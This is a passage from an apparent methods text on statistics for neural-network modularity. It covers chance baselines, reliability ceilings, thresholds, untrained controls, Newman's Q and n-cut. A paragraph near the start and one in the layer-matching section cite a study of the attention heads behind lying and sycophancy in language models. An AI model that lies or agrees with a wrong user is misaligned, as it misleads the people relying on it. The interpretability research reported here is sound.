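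In larger networks, almost any overlap is above chance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit behind a single task, using thousands of combinations of reasonable analysis settings. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, which is about 45 times chance for circuits of the median size (200 of 32,491 connections). The median pair had an index of only 0.04. Differences in size must account for part of this low overlap, because some circuits had 10 connections and others 10,000, and a pair with those sizes can't have an index above 0.001. Overlap between tasks can also be low but far above chance, as with the 3.0% that Han and colleagues found for tasks from different domains.

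Dividing by the chance level doesn't make overlap comparable between networks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads that matter most for lying with those that matter most for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. In a small model, Gemma-2-2B, the two sets shared 13 of 15 heads (87%), or 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, they shared 57 of 72 (79%), or 56 times chance. The larger model has a higher ratio despite sharing a smaller fraction of heads because the ratio's maximum is N/k, the total number of heads divided by the number in each set, which is about 14 for the small model and 71 for the large one.

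### Chance level for whole profiles

The textbook chance level for cosine similarity is zero. If the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is used as an axis, their cosine is the second vector's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With 4,096 neurons, random cosines center on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be very unusual.

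Real profiles rarely behave like this, because many of them contain no negative numbers. Mean absolute activations and firing probabilities are always zero or above, so all such profiles point in roughly the same direction to begin with. Shuffling the values in one profile across its units gives a better chance level. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the cosine is

chance cosine = (mean of a × mean of b) / (root mean square of a × root mean square of b)

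For the profiles (1, 2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 1), the chance cosine is 1.5² / 2.5 = 0.9. Their actual cosine is 0.8, which is below chance and consistent with their negative correlation. For two long lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance cosine is (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75.

Hsieh and Lian found a cosine of 0.755 between the profiles for Yami and English, which list each neuron's probability of firing. Two unrelated profiles would have a cosine of about 0.75 if their values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Firing probabilities are unlikely to be spread that way, so the true chance level could be higher or lower. Still, a cosine of this size need not reflect any shared processing. The difference between 0.755 for English and 0.888 for Filipino, which is related to Yami, is more informative than either value.

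Hsieh and Lian also compared sets of language-specific neurons, each containing at most 1% of the total. Averaged over nine models, the Jaccard index was 0.152 for the Yami and Filipino sets and 0.013 for the Yami and English sets. Random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005, so the Yami and English sets overlapped slightly more than chance, although the other measure gave the two languages what looks like a high similarity. The Yami set's overlap with a joint set for Russian, Vietnamese and Korean was 0.000, which may well be because those three languages were among those used for contrast when selecting the Yami neurons.

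Profiles with negative entries can also have high cosines for every pair of categories if they share a large common component. If the common part is three times as long as each profile's own part, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, every pair has a cosine of 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. Raw activations often have such a component, so a matrix whose cosines all fall between 0.85 and 0.95 can still contain a clear group structure.

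### Matching the baseline to the layers

The formula p / (2 − p) assumes that every neuron in the network is equally likely to be selected. But a method may favour the same few layers for every category. Two sets from those layers will then share more neurons than random sets drawn from the whole network, even if nothing else connects them.

Consider a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and two sets of 100. Drawn from the whole network, the sets share 100²/10,000 = 1 neuron on average, a Jaccard index of 0.005. If both sets lie entirely in the last layer, they share 100²/1,000 = 10 neurons on average, an index of 10/190 = 0.053. An observed index of 0.053 would be ten times the uniform baseline and exactly equal to a layer-matched one. In general, the layer-matched baseline is

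expected number of shared units = sum over layers of (units from A in the layer × units from B in the layer) / (size of the layer)

This baseline makes it harder to show that two categories share units, because the overlap has to exceed what would be expected just from the categories using the same layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* applies it by shuffling the labels of attention heads within each layer 10,000 times. In all eight models tested this way, the overlap between lying and sycophancy was far above the shuffled values.

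Layer matching also matters for a claim of low similarity, because two sets can share few neurons simply by lying in different layers. If the arithmetic set lies in layers 3 to 5 and the Spanish set in layers 8 to 10, the layer-matched expected overlap is zero, so finding no shared neurons adds nothing to the observation that the layers differ.

Analysing each layer separately avoids much of the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) draws separate random sets for each layer because the layers of its networks differ in size. In the recurrent layers, the neurons that mattered for different modes of speaking, such as vocalised and mimed speech, overlapped five to eight times as much as random sets. Layers can also give very different matrices, and a single matrix for the whole network would mix their patterns. *Query-Adaptive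 Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) takes the 500 most active neurons in each layer for a range of subjects. In layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects overlapped heavily. Blocks of similar subjects appeared in layer 15 and were clearest in layer 25. By layer 35, the overlap had risen again and the blocks had faded.

A random circuit can be defined in more than one way. A random set of connections usually doesn't form a path from input to output, so it is a fairly weak baseline for a working circuit. Hanna and colleagues found a median Jaccard index of 0.11 between the circuits for different language tasks, and they note that the statistical significance of such values depends on how a random circuit is defined.

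### The reliability ceiling

Suppose a researcher measures the Spanish profile twice, using different Spanish texts each time. The two results will differ somewhat, because each neuron's score depends on the texts. If the similarity between the two Spanish profiles is only 0.5, a similarity of 0.45 between Spanish and French is high. Without the repeat measurement, the researcher could mistake 0.45 for evidence that the two languages have largely separate parts.

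For correlations, the psychologist Charles Spearman's attenuation formula describes this limit:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of a × reliability of b)

The true correlation is the one that unlimited data would give. The reliability of a profile is the correlation between two independent measurements of it. The formula assumes that each measured score is a true score plus an error, and that errors in one profile are unrelated to everything else. These errors increase the spread of each profile, and therefore the denominator of the correlation, but on average they don't change the numerator.

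If both reliabilities are 0.5, the square root of their product is also 0.5, so even two categories with identical true profiles would have an observed correlation of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then imply a true correlation of 0.8. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of only 0.44.

A simple way to estimate a profile's reliability is to split the category's examples into two halves and compare the profiles they produce. The similarity between them, r, estimates the reliability of a profile made from half the data. The profile from all the data has a reliability of about 2r / (1 + r), so if r is 0.5, the full profile's reliability is about 0.67.

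There is no equally simple formula for the Jaccard index, but researchers can directly compare its value for two categories with its value for two samples of one category. Several studies have measured the same-category value, mostly for circuits, and some of the values are low.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined three simple language tasks in three small models. They drew 100 new datasets from each original dataset by sampling its examples with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each one. The average Jaccard index between circuits for the same task was 0.561. It was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. It would be surprising if new prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones, but the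 order of the averages may not mean much, because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

They traced the instability to the individual scores. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of replacing each connection for each prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With attribution patching, a faster way to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A connection just above the selection cutoff drops out when its score falls slightly, so small changes in score can produce different circuits. Many of their circuits were also tiny. In a circuit of seven connections, swapping one for another lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 6/8 = 0.75.

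Some of this noise comes from the estimate rather than the network. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared two ways of scoring connections on four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The established method, integrated gradients, gives every step between the two inputs the same weight. Their alternative weights each step by how much the activation changes during that step. The circuits it found in different samples were at least as similar to one another as those from the established method, and often more similar. They also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

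A low ceiling may also have a cause inside the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade texts. It splits the data for each task in half ten times and compares the top 100 connections from the two halves. The overlap was high for every task in the Qwen models. The paper suggests that overlap was weaker elsewhere because a model may have several equivalent routes to the same judgement, and different halves of the data select different ones. If so, two categories could use the same routes and still show low overlap, because the data for each category selected different ones.

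Larger samples may raise the ceiling, which is the average similarity between circuits found from different samples of the same category. For each image class, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds 20 circuits from samples of 8 images, then 20 from samples of 16, and so on up to 128, and plots their average similarity against sample size. If the curve is still rising at the sample size used to compare categories, some of the dissimilarity between categories is sampling noise.

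The chance level and the ceiling together give a scale for the observed similarity:

position = (observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A position of 0 means that two categories are no more alike than unrelated sets, and 1 means they are as alike as two samples of one category. Suppose the observed Jaccard index is 0.05 and the chance level is 0.005. The position is 0.08 if the ceiling is 0.60, but 0.47 if the ceiling is 0.10, and the same index then no longer counts as low. In *SelectInfer*, groups of ten prompts from one task had overlaps of 59% to 70%. If those are Jaccard indices, the position for different tasks is about 0, which is much stronger evidence of different sets than the 25% overlap alone.

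### Moving the selection threshold

The fraction of units that a researcher selects affects the chance level and also the overlap itself. To see by how much, suppose that the scores in two profiles are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5. Selecting the top units from each then gives these values on average:

| Selected fraction | Jaccard index | Chance level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
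| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.053 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.069 | 0.0050 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.028 | 0.0005 | 56 |

The profiles are the same in every row. A researcher who selects half the units could report that the categories share many of the selected units, while one who selects 0.1% could report that they share fewer than 3%. The ratio to chance rises as fewer units are selected, so the second researcher could also report that the overlap is 56 times chance. Neither figure can be compared with one from a study that used a different threshold.

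Scores in real networks often have a different distribution, with a few very high values and many near zero. The overlap can then fall as more units are selected, because the order of the low-scoring units is mostly noise. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores the neurons of a language model, Pythia-1B, in two ways, only one of which includes a neuron's effects through later layers of neurons. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so the Jaccard index fell from 0.72 to 0.21. Both comparisons use the same task and model, so the choice of scoring method and threshold alone can produce an index that would look low if it came from comparing two categories.

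Reporting overlap at only one threshold therefore leaves out most of the information. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) compares the words that matter for predicting a person's brain activity with those that matter for predicting the next word. It plots their overlap over a range of thresholds and summarizes it by the area under the curve. The same plot for neurons, with the chance level and the ceiling drawn in, would show whether two categories are dissimilar at every threshold or only at the one a researcher chose.

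### Neurons for image classes and kinds of text

Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) set the threshold by the loss of accuracy rather than fixing a fraction in advance. Their study was also early in combining overlap, damage and an untrained network, and it shows why random sets are not a sufficient baseline.

They studied two trained models. One was a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image the way a language model processes tokens. Its categories were 20 groups of image classes, such as fish, insects and reptiles. The other was Mistral 7B, whose categories were 19 kinds of text. In both models, the candidates were the neurons between attention layers.

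For Mistral, the goal was to bring the accuracy of next-token prediction on a category down to about 80% of its original value. The researchers then measured accuracy on all the other categories. Here are five of the 19, as percentages of the original accuracy:

| Neurons removed for | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Code | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Chemistry | 98 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
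| Biology | 98 | 96 | 78 | 100 | 99 |
| Code | 96 | 98 | 99 | 78 | 99 |
| Patents | 90 | 78 | 86 | 96 | 78 |

The first four rows look modular. Removing the chemistry neurons makes chemistry lose 21% of its accuracy and physics lose 2%. But removing the patent neurons harms chemistry as much as removing the chemistry neurons does, while removing the chemistry neurons does not affect patents. One possible reason is that patents contain a lot of chemistry. Another is that the neuron sets varied considerably in size, and removing a larger set should do more damage.

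Other results were less intuitive. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, much lower than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings did. The researchers also gave the damaged models multiple-choice exams. Removing the neurons for medical articles reduced accuracy in professional medicine to 65% of its original value, but removing the neurons for court opinions left accuracy in professional law at 100%. Removing the code neurons raised accuracy in abstract algebra to 118%, though this exam has only 100 questions, so a few answers can make that difference.

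In the vision transformer, related classes also tended to lose accuracy together. Fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles did so, and the neurons for insects overlapped heavily with those for other invertebrates. The damage was again asymmetric, since removing class A's neurons could harm class B more than removing class B's neurons harmed class A.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the selected sets using the one-sided overlap. In the vision transformer, a set contained 12.5% of the neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the chance level in a typical cell ranged from about 0.07 to 0.19, depending on the size of the other set. For Mistral, they compared the top 1% for every category, so the chance level was 0.01 in every cell.

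They also tested whether the selected neurons have similar incoming weights. They grouped each layer's neurons by these weights, into 96 clusters in the vision transformer and 128 in Mistral, and measured how unevenly a category's neurons were distributed over the clusters. The neurons were more concentrated in the trained models than in untrained ones, especially in the early layers of the vision transformer and in the early and late layers of Mistral. The clusters only partially matched the sets of neurons selected by activity, so they could not replace that selection.

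### The untrained network as a control

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the selection in untrained copies of both models, with random weights. An untrained network can't recognise a fish or continue a patent, so it has no specialised parts in any useful sense. Yet pairs of categories with a high overlap in the trained model tended to have a high overlap in the untrained one, although the size of the overlaps differed.

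Training reduced extreme overlaps, most of all between categories that seem unrelated. Some similar classes, such as the two groups of vehicles, hardly overlapped in the untrained vision transformer but overlapped much more in the trained one. In Mistral, overlaps generally fell, but those between related texts, such as medical abstracts and medical articles, stayed the same or grew.

Pochinkov and colleagues see the resemblance as support for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain small sub-networks well suited to training. Their experiment is poor evidence for this because it compared each trained model with a fresh random copy, not with the weights its own training started from. A neuron in the trained model therefore has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in the random copy.

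The two networks have the same design and inputs, which is enough to explain the resemblance. Two kinds of medical text contain many of the same tokens. Even random weights turn similar inputs into similar activations, so the same neurons will score highly for both. Li and Li's two grammar tasks, which had a 15.3% overlap before training, are another example. Blocks in a similarity matrix can therefore show that the categories have similar inputs without showing that the network has learned to process them with shared parts.

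A later study, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), measures this effect in language models by searching for small groups of activation dimensions that pick out one kind of word. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was between 0.76 and 0.84 in trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in untrained copies. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities among the inputs that pass through the random weights. In the three models tested, between a third and a half of the trained network's advantage over guessing was present without training. But almost none of the groups in the untrained copies reached the paper's threshold for a usable detector.

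Resemblance to a brain can also arise without training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measures how well image networks match human brain activity. An untrained network matched the earliest visual areas better than any of the trained ones did, and this held across five sets of random starting weights. Pochinkov and colleagues used a single untrained copy of each model, so they can't tell how much their result depends on the starting weights.

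Training changes much of the structure of a network's activity. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares networks by each input's nearest neighbours, the other inputs that produce the most similar activity. In image networks, two untrained copies of the same design shared 83% of these neighbours on average, while a trained and an untrained copy shared only 19%. In language models, trained and untrained copies shared 20% to 40%. These results are compatible with those of Pochinkov and colleagues, since broad categories such as medical text and computer code can remain far apart while the neighbours within each category change completely.

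To use the control, a researcher computes the same matrix for several untrained copies of the network and compares the difference between within-group and cross-group similarity. Suppose the averages are 0.40 within groups and 0.05 across them in the trained network, and 0.30 and 0.10 in the untrained copies. The difference is 0.35 after training and 0.20 before. Attributing only the remaining 0.15 to training assumes that the trained network keeps the similarity inherited from the inputs and adds to it. If training instead replaced most of that similarity with learned structure that happens to follow the same groups, 0.15 understates the effect of training.

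## Turning a similarity matrix into a modularity score

A matrix of 46 categories has 1,035 pairs, too many to judge by eye. Researchers therefore reduce the matrix to a single score, which they can compare with the score expected by chance, or with that of an untrained copy of the network or another model. Any such score leaves out some information about the matrix. The same methods work on matrices with a row for each neuron, which can show possible modules directly.

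### Within-group and cross-group means

The simplest summary starts from groups fixed in advance, such as arithmetic and language, and compares two averages:

difference = within-group mean − cross-group mean

ratio = within-group mean / cross-group mean

Both averages leave out the diagonal. In the invented matrix of addition, multiplication, Spanish and French, the averages are 0.38 and 0.05, so the difference is 0.33 and the ratio is 7.6. For Han and colleagues' 46 tasks, the difference is 9.9 percentage points and the ratio is 4.3.

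The ratio doesn't show how high the similarities are. Within-group and cross-group means of 0.40 and 0.10 have a ratio of 4, and so do means of 0.04 and 0.01. In the second case, even related categories have very low similarity, perhaps because the profiles are unreliable. The ratio is also unstable when the cross-group mean is close to zero. If that mean falls from 0.002 to 0.001, the ratio doubles, although only a few neurons may have changed. The difference doesn't show how large one mean is relative to the other. It is 0.30 for means of 0.40 and 0.10, and also for means of 0.90 and 0.60, where categories from different groups are very similar. Reporting both means avoids these problems.

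Near-duplicate categories raise the within-group mean. Suppose the arithmetic group contains addition, multiplication and a reworded version of the addition task. The two addition tasks have a similarity of 0.80, and every other pair in the matrix has 0.10. The within-group mean for arithmetic is (0.80 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.33, compared with 0.10 across groups. This difference could be mistaken for an arithmetic block, but it comes entirely from the duplicated addition task, because addition is no more similar to multiplication than to categories in other groups.

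The within-group mean can also combine a strong group with one that hardly exists. If addition and multiplication have a similarity of 0.70, and Spanish and French have a similarity of 0.06, the mean is 0.38. Large groups also have more influence on the mean. A group of 20 categories has 190 pairs and a group of 5 has 10, so the larger group supplies 95% of the pairs. Calculating a separate mean for each group makes both problems visible.

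### The label-permutation test

A difference between the means could be an accident of how the researcher sorted the categories. A label-permutation test estimates how often a difference this large would occur if the group labels had nothing to do with similarity:

1. Calculate the difference with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the categories, without changing the matrix.
3. Calculate the difference again.
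4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count the shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is (1 + this count) / (1 + the number of shuffles). The test shuffles whole categories because entries in the same row are not independent. If the Spanish profile is noisy, all its similarities are likely to be low. A standard test would treat the 1,035 pairs as independent measurements, although they come from only 46 profiles.

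In a small matrix, even perfect blocks can't produce a small p-value, because there are too few ways to divide the categories:

| Categories | Groups | Possible divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two of 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | two of 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | two of 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 12 | three of 4 | 5,775 | 0.0002 |

Near-duplicate categories can make the p-value too small. Suppose a researcher has six tasks, each in two wordings, and sorts them into two groups of three tasks. Two wordings of the same task have a similarity of 0.80, and all other pairs have 0.10, so the tasks don't form any groups. There are 462 ways to divide the 12 categories into two groups of six. Only 10 of them, including the real one, keep both wordings of every task together, and these 10 give the largest difference. The p-value is therefore 10/462, or about 0.02. If the researcher keeps the two wordings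 of each task together when shuffling, every division gives the same difference and the p-value is 1.

A small p-value shows that the groups match the pattern of similarity. It doesn't show that training produced the pattern, so the comparison with untrained copies is still needed.

### Clustering and the adjusted Rand index

If no groups are fixed in advance, a clustering algorithm can produce some. Hierarchical clustering starts with each category in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. In a common version, the similarity of two clusters is the average similarity over all pairs of categories with one from each cluster.

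In the invented matrix, the algorithm merges addition with multiplication at a similarity of 0.40, then Spanish with French at 0.36. The only merge left would join the two pairs at 0.05, and this large drop in similarity is a reason to stop at two clusters.

The algorithm returns clusters for any matrix. Suppose the true similarity of every pair is 0.20 and noise spreads the measured values between 0.17 and 0.23. A researcher who asks for two clusters still gets two, and because the algorithm merges the most similar categories first, the within-cluster mean will usually be higher than the cross-cluster mean. A permutation test on the same matrix would be circular. One solution is to find the clusters with half of the examples and calculate the difference between the two means with the other half, where the noise is different.

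The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match groups that the researcher expected. It counts pairs of categories:

- N is the number of pairs in total.
- g is the number of pairs that the expected groups put together.
- h is the number of pairs that the clusters put together.
- a is the number of pairs that both put together.

If the two groupings were unrelated, a would be E = g × h / N on average. The index is

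adjusted Rand index = (a − E) / ((g + h)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when the algorithm's groups match the expected groups exactly, and it averages 0 when the two groupings are unrelated. Suppose the expected groups are three arithmetic tasks and three languages, and the algorithm puts German with the arithmetic tasks. The six categories form 15 pairs (N). The expected grouping puts 6 of those pairs together (g), the algorithm puts 7 together (h), and 4 are together in both (a). The number expected to be together in both by chance (E) is gh/N = 2.8. The maximum is taken as the average of g and h, which is 6.5, so misplacing one category lowers the index from 1 to (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

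With four categories in two pairs, the index can only be 1 or −0.5, and a random division into pairs scores 1 a third of the time. The index also doesn't show how distinct the clusters are. If every within-group similarity is 0.11 and every cross-group similarity is 0.10, the algorithm still finds the expected groups and the index is 1.

### Newman's Q for a similarity matrix

Newman's Q is the measure of structural modularity that Béna and Goodman calculated for the wiring of their network. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, apply it to a similarity matrix by treating similarities as connections. They set the diagonal to zero and divide every entry by the sum of all entries, so that each becomes a share of the total. Then

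Q = sum over groups of [share inside the group − (share in the group's rows)²]

The squared term is the share of total similarity expected inside the group if similarity depended only on the row totals. For example, if a group's rows contain half of the total similarity, half of that half, or a quarter of the total, would fall inside the group.

Take four categories in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.4 within pairs and 0.1 across them. Each row adds up to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the whole matrix adds up to 2.4. The four within-pair entries add up to 1.6, which is 2/3 of the total. Each pair's rows contain half of the total, so the expected share is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Therefore

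Q = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

Dividing every entry by ten leaves all the shares unchanged, so Q is still 1/6. For two equal pairs, Q depends only on the ratio of the two means, and so it has the ratio's main weakness. Here are four matrices of this type:

| Within | Cross | Difference | Ratio | Q | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.17 | 1 |
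| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.07 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.1 | −0.15 | 1 |

The negative values occur even though categories in the same pair are always more similar, because the diagonal is empty but the expected share assumes that similarity could fall there too. With two pairs, Q is positive only if the within-pair similarity is more than twice the cross-pair similarity. This effect shrinks as groups grow. With two groups of ten categories and the same similarities of 0.4 within groups and 0.1 between them, Q is 0.28 instead of 0.17. The maximum Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, so it is 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four. Values of Q are therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of categories.

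Q also requires nonnegative entries. Subtracting a baseline from the profiles can make some cosines negative, and taking their absolute values would count opposite profiles as similar.

### High scores from random graphs

So far, the groups were fixed before the calculation, but researchers often search for the grouping with the highest Q instead. Even ten categories can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so some grouping may score well by chance.

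*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that random graphs, which are networks whose connections depend only on chance, can have modularity scores (Q) as high as those of real networks. Some sets of nodes happen to have more connections among themselves, and a search finds them. *The modularity of random graphs on the hyperbolic plane* (2021) cites a proof that the highest Q is almost always between 2/3 and 0.8 in large random graphs where every node has three connections. Newman had found values from 0.3 to 0.8 in several real networks.

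The highest Q falls as connections become denser, roughly as 1/√d in random graphs where each node has a large number d of connections. A similarity matrix in which every category overlaps with every other is therefore less prone to this problem than one that is mostly zeros. Very small sets of selected neurons can produce a matrix that is mostly zeros.

*Modularity and random graphs* (2025) warns that comparing the best grouping of a matrix with randomly chosen groupings of the same matrix is likely to give a false positive, because only the best grouping was found by searching for a high modularity score, Q. A fairer test is to generate random matrices, search for the best grouping in each, and compare their Q values with that of the original matrix.

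### Grouping neurons instead of categories

A category matrix can suggest that arithmetic and Spanish use different neurons, but it doesn't divide the network into parts. A matrix with one row and one column per neuron can, because a block of high values in it corresponds to a set of neurons that behave alike, and therefore to a possible module.

Neurons can behave alike in different ways. Lange and colleagues distinguish upstream similarity, which depends on what drives two neurons, from downstream similarity, which depends on what the neurons affect. They measure each in two ways:

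| Measure | Type | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations vary together over many inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | small changes to the same parts of the input affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changing either neuron affects the same output scores |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | one neuron's effect on the error depends on the other's activation |

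All four measures ignore sign, so neurons that always vary in opposite directions count as similar. Each measure can be computed with or without a correction for each neuron's overall scale, which makes eight measures.

The researchers trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and discarded 21 with an accuracy below 80%. For each layer of 64 neurons, they calculated all eight matrices and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. The upstream measures mostly produced groupings similar to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. The result was much the same with every method they tried for comparing groupings.

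A small invented example shows how this can happen. Four neurons respond to one of two features of a digit, and each affects the score of one of two answers:

| Neuron | Responds to | Affects the score of |
|---|---|---|
| A | loops | 8 |
| B | loops | 1 |
| C | straight strokes | 8 |
| D | straight strokes | 1 |

Upstream similarity groups A with B and C with D, while downstream similarity groups A with C and B with D. Both groupings are correct, even though the adjusted Rand index between them is −0.5. Researchers need the upstream grouping to find out which neurons detect loops, and the downstream grouping to predict the damage to the answer "8".

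The same distinction applies to category profiles. Mean activation is an upstream measure. Attribution combines an upstream part, the change in activation between two inputs, with a downstream part, the gradient. Two category matrices of the same network can therefore differ because only one is built from profiles that include effects on the output.

Training accounted for only part of these results. When Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks, much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present, but the agreement among upstream measures appeared only after training. Upstream and downstream groupings disagreed slightly more in the untrained networks. It is unclear whether recognising digits has a modular solution, so networks trained on tasks with obvious parts might show better agreement.

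Lange and colleagues also tested dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout raised Q more than the two other training methods they compared, which penalise large weights, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over more neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, probably so that one could replace another. As with near-duplicate categories, a high Q can come from redundancy, even if no group has a distinct function.

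### Groups in the wiring

Neurons can also be grouped by their connections, which requires no inputs at all. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. They score a division into groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over groups of (total strength of connections leaving the group) / (total strength of connections at the group's neurons)

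A low n-cut means most of the connection strength stays inside the groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of strength that crosses between groups. For 12 random groups of equal size, about 11/12 of the strength should cross, giving an n-cut of about 11.

Testing every possible division would take far too long, so the researchers use spectral clustering. This method calculates a few eigenvectors of the graph, which give each neuron a set of values that are similar for strongly connected neurons. These values are the neuron's coordinates, and a standard algorithm then groups neurons whose coordinates are close.

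The algorithm can find some groups even in random weights. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled network too. The comparison shows whether the grouping depends on how the weights are arranged, beyond how many are strong or weak. Unlike the label-permutation test, which changes only the category labels, this test changes the network's wiring.

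In one experiment, they trained networks with four layers of 256 neurons on handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights and looked for ten groups. These are the average n-cuts:

| Training | Trained network | Shuffled weights | Share crossing, trained | Share crossing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 7.14 | 7.40 | 71% | 74% |
| With dropout | 6.69 | 7.42 | 67% | 74% |

All 20 networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled versions, so the result is statistically very clear. But the groups are far from separate, since about two thirds or more of the connection strength crosses between them. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which reports similar experiments, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that paper's shuffle test on ten networks trained on small colour photographs, one had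 a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, while five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs.

The score also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided each network into only two groups, none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. Some networks trained with a penalty on large weights had an n-cut near zero only because a few tiny groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks because the score didn't reflect how the great majority of neurons were connected.

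A low n-cut can also come from the distribution of weights alone. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks with an extra penalty that encourages separate groups. Without removing any weights, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffling the weights of these networks lowered it further, to 8.14. So despite their lower n-cut, the networks trained with the penalty were on average less clusterable than their shuffled versions, which serve as the chance baseline.

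Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form because different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks to take two images side by side and output the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network can process the two images separately in this task. In a control task, both images belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. Compared with their shuffled versions, networks trained on the addition task were more clusterable than those trained on the control task, but their n-cuts were not lower. This gives the idea some support, though it doesn't show that any group processed just one of the images.

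### Testing whether the groups matter

Hod and colleagues tested groups like these by removing them. They clustered the neurons of several image classifiers using either the neurons' weights or correlations between their activations. Groups could span several layers, so they split each one by layer. They then compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This controls for size and layer, since removing more neurons, or neurons from a more sensitive layer, does more damage.

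The researchers measured a group's importance by how much accuracy the network lost when they removed the group. If the groups were no different from random ones, their ranks among random groups would be evenly spread. They summarized the ranks with a statistic that is about 0.98 when ranks are evenly spread and higher when many groups rank near the top. It was between 1.10 and 2.54 in all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so the clusterings contained more highly important groups than random selection would produce.

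Hod and colleagues scored the average group on a scale where 1 means the same damage as a random group and 1.2 means about 1.5 times as much. In VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, the averages were between 1.06 and 1.21. In a similar classifier for small photographs, they were between 0.68 and 0.96, so the average group mattered less than a random one, even though an unusual number of groups ranked near the top. A network can have a few important groups and many that matter little, and neither an average nor a count of high ranks is enough to describe this.

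The results for categories are more relevant to a similarity matrix. If a group of neurons specialised in certain image classes, removing it should harm those classes much more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected class. In all 20 combinations, the average gap was smaller for the groups than for random sets of neurons. This was true even in VGG-16, where removing the groups did more damage overall.

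The neurons in a group still responded to related features, however. The researchers generated an image to activate each group as strongly as possible, and the real groups usually reached higher activations than the random ones. A group might, for example, detect a texture that occurs in many classes. If so, a network could have specialised parts without handling any two categories separately, and a category similarity matrix would not show those parts.

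### Measuring specialisation in built-in modules

It is easier to interpret a score when the researcher knows where the modules are. In the networks of Béna and Goodman, these are the two sub-networks that each receive one handwritten digit. The 2021 article measured in three ways how far each sub-network specialises in its own digit:

- **Retraining.** The researchers froze the sub-network, retrained only its final connections to name one of the digits, and measured its accuracy.
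- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of weights that were best at recognising one digit, then counted how many were in each sub-network.
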